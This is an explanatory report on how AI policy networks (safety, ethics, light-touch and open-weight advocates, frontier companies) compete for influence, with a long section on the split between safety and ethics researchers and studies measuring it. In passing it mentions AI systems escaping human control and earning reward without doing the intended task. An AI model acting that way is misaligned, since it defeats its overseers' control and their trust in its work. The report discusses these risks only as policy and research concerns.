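# How networks within the AI field compete for political influence and where they cooperate

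## The networks, their aims and the decisions they contest

Political activity around artificial intelligence (AI) grew quickly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Spending on AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026). The people who build, study and fund the technology want different things from governments. They form several networks of people and organisations that share work, funding, employers or beliefs but have no formal membership.

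The safety network consists of researchers, funders and advocates who mainly fear catastrophe from highly capable AI. The ethics network focuses on present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour abuse and concentrated corporate power. The light-touch network consists of investors, executives and advocates who want few rules and want them to be uniform across the United States. Another group defends open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify the models. The frontier companies, which train the most capable models and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have their own interests, and so do their employees.

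Observers divide the AI field in different ways. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, sorted it into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, the last of whom talk about national security and competition. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, borrowed the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain's division into accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, distinguished only between people who expect new rules to protect society from harm and people who expect them to protect established companies from competition. The groups are hard to separate partly because the same person or firm can belong to opposing ones in almost any scheme.

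### The safety network

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the network's best-known scientific advocates. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded research centres on the subject, is one of its main funders and also an investor in Anthropic. The network's members worry about AI-assisted biological weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that escape human control, among other dangers. According to Tran, they want licences for frontier models, compulsory audits before release and an international body to coordinate standards.

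The network's strongest argument is that competition discourages caution. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so even if all of them would prefer to be cautious, they may never be unless something binds them all. The network also prefers checks before release to lawsuits afterwards, because some of the harms would be irreversible.

Members disagree about whether to work inside the frontier companies or campaign against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for building in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company's practices spread to its competitors. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei reports that after a few such conversations, the other companies take an interest in the practice. He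 concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

Many in the network think the drawbacks of Anthropic's approach outweigh its benefits. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on Amodei's earlier writing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's commitment to racing towards superintelligence and to Amodei's use of "doomerism" for the views of people who are more worried. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both prominent advocates of restraint, want to halt or slow development until researchers can interpret and control the systems. Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He prefers pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development without stopping it.

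### The ethics network

This network grew out of research on how automated systems affect people who have little power over them. Its organisations include Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute. According to Finn's *The Data Center Storm* (2026), AI Now is a research and advocacy group that dates from 2017 and takes no money from corporate donors. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an older civil liberties group, works on many of the same laws.

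Members ask for bias audits of hiring software, consumer protection cases, antitrust action against the largest technology companies, and a strong role for state and local government. Existing institutions could deliver most of this, and New York City already requires the bias audits. The AI Now Institute also campaigns against new data centres. In *AI Regulation*, it argues that they consume capital, energy, land and water for largely unproven technologies, whose promised productivity gains have yet to reach millions of workers.

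The strongest argument is that these harms have identifiable victims today and that regulators know how to investigate them. On this view, a legislature with limited time should address these harms first, and the rules it writes will also constrain the companies that might cause something worse later. Not all members of the network dismiss technical danger. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, separates real safety problems from what the AI Now Institute's *Featured Work* page calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and would apply established risk assessment methods to the real problems. The dispute between the two research communities began before their lobbying, and it affects how each interprets the other's arguments.

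The ethics network is also wary of companies that ask for regulation. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute says AI companies insisted in 2023 that they were firmly "pro-regulation", and cites their later conduct as proof that such promises are fickle.

### The light-touch network

This network's representatives are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group; and David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Critics often call the whole network accelerationist, but only some members use that label for themselves. Its chief demand is preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws and set one national standard.

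Sacks, who has made the case most forcefully, argues that audits and compliance teams are fixed costs. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that a large company with a single family of models can absorb these costs, but firms that build small custom models for business customers cannot. He also argues that product liability already threatens any developer whose system enables a damaging cyberattack. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and said they can slow down tomorrow if they think their unreleased models are too dangerous.

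That last point is central to the safety network's case because, if it is right, competition does not prevent the leading companies from pausing. How long they could pause depends on the size of their lead. Another column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. With a lead of that size, two companies could pause for some weeks and keep most of it, but they could hardly pause for a year.

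The argument against varied state laws is more practical. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said that some online safety laws require a service to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information it would need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure deserves little weight because it rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and some $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Opponents of preemption reply that state laws have not formed a conflicting patchwork. More than 130 civil society groups told Congress that states had passed few regulatory bills and had deliberately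 harmonised them (Orlando Advocate, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*).

### Advocates of open-weight models

In July 2026, reports circulated that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Much of the industry responded with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories included Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mozilla, the chipmaker Nvidia, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so this network overlaps with all the others.

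The signatories want computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. On economic grounds, they argue that a hospital or factory running its own copy of a model controls its data and cannot become dependent on one supplier. On security, they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models, and that many outside examiners find flaws that a closed company misses. They concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace.

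Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban on such models but disputed the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. To settle the dispute, he proposed testing every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, and the answer may well be different for software, which defenders can patch in days, than for disease.

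### The frontier companies and their employees

Frontier companies want to keep building and selling advanced AI, and their leaders increasingly want rules that also bind their competitors. Anthropic's requests are the most detailed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes oversight modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test any system trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block the release of a system that failed. Amodei explains that the company had earlier asked only for transparency because nobody could yet say precisely what to test for.

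OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 that developers prove their safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. They consider perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the most promising basis for the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They say they want shared standards because caution otherwise puts a company at a disadvantage, and they cite their own decision to pause training and evaluation of their most capable models in September.

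The same companies also contain opponents of regulation, and sometimes one person supports both sides. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed that November proposal. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.* reported that he also backs Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who oppose most AI regulation. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

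Employees have become a political force in their own right, with causes drawn from both the safety and ethics networks. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees, took up the safety network's cause of pacing. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but left open whether anybody should use them yet. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI staff signed another letter, urging their employers to resist pressure to loosen limits on military use. It followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the latter a traditional concern of the ethics network, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter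 urging limits on military AI*.

### Five contested questions

The table gives the usual position of each network's leading bodies. Individual members often depart from it.

| Question | Safety network | Ethics network | Light-touch network | Open-weight advocates | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Keep them | Keep and extend them | Replace with one national standard | No joint position | Anthropic backed several; OpenAI welcomes a federal framework |
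| Testing before release | Compulsory for the most capable models | Compulsory, including tests for bias | Voluntary standards and product liability | Favour testing; oppose limits without demonstrated harm | Anthropic: compulsory. OpenAI: safeguards before each threshold |
| Open weights | Wary, since release is irreversible | Not a main demand | Protect them | Protect them | Anthropic: no ban, but test. OpenAI signed the letter |
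| Chip export controls | Many in favour | Not a main demand | Divided | No joint position | Anthropic strongly in favour |
| Slowing development | Yes; some want a halt | Restrict data centres | Leave it to the companies | No joint position | Pace, without stopping |

The safety and ethics networks agree most closely on state laws. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a draft bill with a clause that would have blocked state rules on model development for three years. The consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety organisation, both opposed the clause for different reasons, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États américains* (2026). Public Citizen complained that the draft left out algorithmic discrimination and consumer fraud, while the Alliance wanted states to keep their own safeguards against advanced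 AI.

Chip controls, which limit sales of advanced processors to China, divide people who otherwise agree about regulation. Hausenloy (2025), in *UnHerd*, counted Nvidia among the accelerationists and noted its lobbying against the controls, while security hawks in the same administration wanted them tightened. The controls also matter to the debate over how fast AI should advance. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) observes that many leading figures want both to slow AI down and to beat China, aims that call for conflicting policies. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If he is right, the controls would allow the United States to slow down without falling behind China; otherwise, the two aims conflict as the Project describes.

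### Where the decisions are made

States have produced most of the binding AI law in the US. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Advocates testify to committees, supply model provisions and write to governors, whose signature or veto often decides whether a bill becomes law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to undergo audits and accept liability for harms. He then convened an expert working group whose recommendations shaped a milder law, SB 53. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing and asked for a veto, but Governor Ned Lamont signed it.

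Congress could override all of this, so companies concentrate their lobbying and election money there. It has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The networks also influence Congress through the few members who write the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. One clause would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the clause to "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive and federal law would override weaker ones. A Democratic majority takes over the House in January 2027, which improves her proposal's chances.

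Personal access brings influence at the White House because a handful of advisers can produce an executive order without a vote. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist and an opponent of the light-touch network, called the contest for the president's attention "the most brutal fight in Washington" in an interview with Mitchell (*Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, 2026). A December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband funding to states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Such orders are quick to obtain but legally weaker than statutes. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can erase state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

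In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, amend and adopt them. Lobbyists therefore need allies in national capitals as well as technical arguments for officials in Brussels. During the negotiation of the EU's AI Act, American companies asked for exemptions for general-purpose models. Tran judged in October 2025 that corporate lobbying, reluctant member states and US trade pressure had together diluted the act. This is a critic's judgment, and it does not show how much each of the three contributed.

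### Concepts for describing influence

Political scientists have names for several of these arrangements. One is the epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Peter Haas used the term for the marine scientists and ecologists who advised governments around the Mediterranean in the 1970s. They agreed that rivers, sewage and factories were polluting the sea, and they gained positions in and around national ministries. They helped extend a programme that had begun with oil from ships to cover pollution from land, which became the subject of a 1980 treaty.

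An advocacy coalition is a broader group of actors from different institutions who share core policy beliefs and coordinate over years. Around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, a coalition of environmental groups, scientists and sympathetic officials fought for decades to limit building and keep the water clear. Property owners, developers and local governments formed the opposing coalition. The safety network has features of both types of group. Its researchers largely share a theory of the danger and a policy aim, but experts outside the network dispute the standards of evidence, and its funders and campaigners make it look more like an advocacy coalition.

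Regulatory capture occurs when public rules come to serve the interests of those they are meant to regulate. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, approved no new major long-distance airline in 40 years, which benefited the existing airlines. Fear of capture can unite unlikely allies. Mehlman and Perault describe a UK parliamentary report that cited Andreessen Horowitz alongside the Open Markets Institute, a leading critic of corporate concentration, because both had warned that large AI companies might use talk of distant risks to entrench themselves. Sacks now accuses Anthropic of doing this.

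In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern, now called "Baptists and bootleggers", in which moral campaigners and profit-seekers form an alliance, often unspoken, to back the same rule for different reasons. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Compulsory audits of AI models could attract both campaigners who fear catastrophe and large companies that can bear the cost more easily than small rivals. The defence of open weights could create a similar alliance, since it appeals to believers in shared knowledge and to firms that sell the chips and cloud services on which the free models run. Yandle's pattern helps explain why a rule finds enough support to pass, but not whether the rule is good. A Sunday ban might have reduced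 drunkenness even if bootleggers profited from it.

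## The split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

The distrust between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers predates most of their lobbying. In the weeks before ChatGPT's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that he used to think "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the remark exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

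### Origins, methods and diagnoses

Safety research began with philosophical arguments about machines more intelligent than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a machine could be extremely good or extremely bad for humanity, so researchers should work out how to control it before anyone builds it. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, turned worries of this kind into five engineering problems, including systems that earn reward without doing the intended task and systems whose work people cannot easily check. The field was also strongly influenced by effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and by its offshoot longtermism, which stresses the interests of people in the far future.

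Ethics research grew out of the social study of science and technology, critical theory, applied ethics and work on biased data. In *Gender Shades* (2018), for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph did worst on darker-skinned women.

According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers often blame AI failures on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social systems that encode and spread old inequalities. Suppose a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men. A safety researcher might ask why the program learned to imitate past decisions when its developers wanted it to find good employees. An ethics researcher would also ask who decided to automate the choice, who profits from it and how a rejected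 applicant can appeal. To test a system, safety researchers attack it to provoke dangerous behaviour, while ethics researchers audit how it treats different groups of people.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) warns that these descriptions are stereotypes and that many people fit neither. It still finds that many of the disagreements stem from different views of how likely AI is to escape human control. People who expect this to happen eventually will want to spend heavily on prevention now, while those who think it close to impossible will see that spending as waste and may suspect the motives of the people asking for it. The two groups also differ in their values, as safety researchers tend to consider the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest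 burdens.

Bristow and colleagues report that each side also has grievances about the other's behavior. Ethics researchers see safety researchers as a well-funded group from elite universities that has placed its people in influential positions. They also recall that technology companies punished some of those who warned about present harms, and that some of the same companies now invest heavily in safety. Some go further and trace safety research to eugenics, an argument they call the "TESCREAL" critique. Safety researchers complain that their critics answer arguments with ridicule, for instance by dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect".

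### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research.

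The first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. Gebru and Mitchell had both led ethics research at Google and lost their jobs there in the dispute that followed the paper. Neither welcomed the citation. Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

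Gebru and her co-authors replied on 31 March through her Distributed AI Research Institute. They agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarking, and with the view that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions (DAIR, 2023). But they thought that fearmongering and hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these points. They pointed instead to current harms, which included companies' exploitation of workers and massive data theft, synthetic media that reproduced oppression and polluted public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected by these systems to have a say, such as migrants under automated border surveillance and workers who filter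 disturbing outputs.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors overstated their case when they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training addressed none of the ongoing harms, since its signatories had raised propaganda, job losses and liability. Their complaint about the letter's priorities was stronger. It did not mention the workers who filter outputs or the artists whose work companies use, and its main demand covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so products already on sale could have stayed as they were. Still, what the two groups asked of governments overlapped more than their tone suggests.

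### How separate the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measured the split in published research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, most on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics or safety. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Because a trial of this search produced many false positives (41% for safety and 56% for ethics), they then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to discard papers that were not mainly about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

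The researchers labeled papers with only safety keywords as safety, papers with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 papers with both as mixed. They labeled each author the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers. They then built two co-authorship graphs. The author graph includes people with at least two papers and links those who have written together. The paper graph links papers that share an author. The main measure was homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group.

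In a hypothetical network, four safety researchers and four ethics researchers have ten ties among them. Five ties join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers and two cross the divide, so homophily, the share of ties within a group, is 8/10, or 80%. Ties made at random would give about 43%, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs are within a group. Homophily is 5/7, or 71%, for the safety researchers alone and 3/5, or 60%, for the ethics researchers. Both figures are below 80% because each crossing tie counts against both groups but only once in the total.

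Overall homophily in the author graph was 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. In the paper graph it was 71.2%. Roytburg and Miller compared these results with two null models, which are artificial networks that show what chance alone would produce. They made one by shuffling the labels while keeping all the ties, and the other by changing who was tied to whom while keeping each author's number of ties. The real network was significantly more divided than either null model.

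The 83.1% figure does not treat mixed authors as a separate group, although they make up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the author graph, or 51%. The published percentages are consistent only if every counted tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, so the calculation must either ignore ties to mixed authors or assign those authors to a side. Suppose the small example also included one person who works on both subjects and has three ties to safety researchers and two to ethics researchers. Homophily would stay at 80% if the analyst ignored these five ties, but would fall to 8/15, or 53%, if they counted as ties between different groups. Specialists in the two fields do seem to keep apart, but about half of the authors with several papers are mixed.

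A second main result is weaker than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but in their results table they give the figure for authors, not papers. There, 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors run through the best-connected 5% of people. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random, the share is still 86.4%. Almost any two groups in this network would therefore be connected mainly through the same few people, whatever the groups thought of each other.

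The distances between authors are better evidence of a divide. In the graph, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. This gap is moderate, and pairs of ethics authors are connected even less often, at 15.0%. Within seven steps, the difference between same-group and cross-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

Labelling papers by keyword makes all these numbers less certain. "Validation" and "explainability" are on the safety list and "AI regulation" is on the ethics list, so a fairness paper that mentions validation can be labelled mixed, as can a paper on loss of control that recommends regulation. The numbers also cover only conference papers, while safety researchers often publish new work as preprints and blog posts. Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of trust, because people may read and respect each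 other without writing together, and colleagues may write together because they share an employer. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, which need not mean a lack of intellectual exchange. It need not prevent political cooperation either, since organisations can sign the same letter to Congress without publishing together.

### The distraction argument

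Many ethics researchers believe that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from the harm that AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from articles and interviews. Critics say such talk is a distraction because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist.

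Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction risk causes the effects attributed to it. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and others who do not share their commercial interests. Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The assessment is therefore not neutral, but its demand for evidence of cause and effect is fair.

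Whether attention to AI safety comes at the expense of AI ethics depends largely on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Häggström, whose sympathies lie mostly with safety research, points out that interest in one field may spill over to the other. Suppose the public gives AI risks 100 units of attention, of which ethics receives 60. If alarm about extinction raises the total to 150 and the ethics share falls to half, ethics receives 75 units, which is more than before. Ethics researchers could correctly say that they had lost ground to safety, even though safety researchers had not taken any attention from them.

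The largest experimental test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), measured public opinion in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how serious they would be, though not every experiment asked all three questions.

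Headlines about extinction somewhat strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, belief that AI could cause immediate harm rose slightly. In the second, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study found no such drop. In all conditions, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

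Earlier, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Häggström describes an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the pause letter, although the release of GPT-4 and other events could explain the rise. He also cites an experiment by Daniel Friedrich in which people who first considered safety concerns were more supportive of work on ethics problems.

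Experiments on readers cannot show how discussion of one kind of risk affects funding or legislators' time. Hoes and Gilardi's participants gave separate ratings, so they could raise one without lowering another, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a committee that can hold only a few hearings has to choose. An experiment with headlines also cannot show which stories editors would have printed instead. In a University of Zurich release about the experiments, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

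Better evidence would come from grant records, hearing schedules and successive drafts of bills. Single cases are hard to interpret. For example, Public Citizen criticised the June 2026 draft bill for omitting algorithmic discrimination. The omission fits the distraction argument, but business opposition or a shortage of votes could also explain it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about human extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They find that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, safety campaigners have a practical reason to take up some of the ethics network's subjects, although the two networks might then compete for the same audience.

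### The scoping argument

Safety researchers and engineers complain that ethics researchers ask for justice or inclusion, which a developer cannot easily turn into a change to a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Even when a team agrees that a system should be fair, it has to decide which groups to compare, how to measure fairness and how much accuracy to give up.

The complaint fits some proposals much better than others. DAIR's demand that companies disclose their training data is specific, and so is a bias audit of hiring software. Many ethics proposals are also not meant for engineers. A legislature can give rejected applicants a right of appeal, and a city can decline to buy a facial recognition system, without anyone having to define justice in code.

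Safety proposals can be just as vague. Margaret Mitchell objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", and developers would be equally unsure how to meet the letter's demand for systems that are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". "Alignment" with human values is also vague, because people's values conflict and there is no agreed method for combining them. No experiment comparable to Hoes and Gilardi's has tested the scoping argument. To test it, researchers would have to give teams of developers recommendations from both fields and see which they could carry out.

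### Joining communities, worldviews or problems

Some remedies would bring the researchers together. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also want shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it resists manipulation and treats groups fairly. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI already holds conferences for both communities, but its call for papers still tends to put their subjects in separate tracks. Meeting more often might reduce suspicion, but the two fields would still often rely on different funders, and a forced merger could weaken research that benefits from independence.

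A more ambitious aim is to reconcile the two sides' worldviews. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing disputed claims empirically and encouraging "surprising validators", people who say publicly when the other side is right. Häggström suggests that safety researchers stop appealing to generations thousands of years away, since the disaster they fear would kill people alive today. That might remove one source of irritation, but it would not settle how likely AI is to escape control. As long as estimates range from near zero to near certainty, people will disagree about where scarce money should go.

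Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, favour starting with shared research problems. They assembled 3,555 papers, about half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual authors. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. From these scores, the researchers sorted the papers into four types:

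| Type | Typical treatment of the other field | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little or no discussion | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Includes its concerns without debating its positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Debates differences and looks for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Rejects its framing | 32 |

Open hostility is thus rare in papers. Most of it comes from the ethics side, with 26 papers against 6 from the safety side. This fits Häggström's impression that ethics researchers are much more likely to ask safety researchers to be quiet than the reverse. But the 95.4% figure overstates how estranged the two sides are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, yet an ordinary technical paper on robot learning was also counted as disengaged because it had no reason to discuss ethics. The scoring is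 also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only moderate at first, and it improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

The overlap in subject matter is more encouraging. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they claim to, and how to build human preferences into a system. From the papers that engage with both fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh draw five problems for joint work:

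- what an evaluation can prove about a system
- how one safeguard interferes with another
- how to govern open-weight models
- whether systems that are safe separately remain safe together
- how public oversight can restrain a race between developers

AI safety and AI ethics researchers need each other's expertise because safeguards can conflict. Methods that reduce toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups, so a team that measures only toxicity will record an improvement and miss the new harm. Open-weight models also require both kinds of expertise, because rules about publishing models affect both how people might misuse them, which safety researchers study, and who controls and can afford AI, which ethics researchers study.

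This approach requires the least agreement among participants, because people can check whether a benchmark is valid without agreeing about extinction risk. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not claim that it works better than the alternatives. They studied texts, and judging whether communities or worldviews can be joined would take interviews and fieldwork. They also did not test whether joint work creates trust. Most joint work so far concerns values and governance. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack, which is the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

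## Recruiting, training and placing people

Safety and ethics researchers enter their fields by different routes, which helps keep the two groups separate. The safety network has built the more complete system for recruiting, training and placing people. A student can discover AI safety through a book or campus group, take a course, win a grant or research post, and within a few years be advising a senator or testing models for a government.

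### How newcomers join the safety network

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University began studying this route in 2022. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which they published in 2024, examines how the network sustains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says they started with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed four channels: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

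Online community-building includes web forums, where newcomers can debate established researchers, and career advice that steers them towards jobs in the field. Ahmed says recruits have often studied computing, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and many have read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Forecasters estimate when AI will reach particular abilities, and an early estimate gives newcomers a reason to change career now. Researchers post papers on the forums without waiting for peer review, and others quickly build on them.

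Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on a funder's questions. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. Such a contest can reward entrants whether they agree or disagree with the funder, though the funder still chooses the subject. FTX then went bankrupt, which made payment very unlikely. Beckstead pointed entrants to a similar contest at Open Philanthropy, another large funder.

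Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching public debate despite criticism. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed's team also found that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that a relatively small group has disproportionate influence on policy. Such close ties could also leave the network with only one way of thinking.

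Ahmed is not a neutral observer, since she has worked at the AI Now Institute and regards much of the alarm about AI as hype. Her team also chose not to examine the ethics network in similar depth, so they cannot show that the safety network is unusually close-knit. They asked how the network sustains itself, not how many people each channel brings in.

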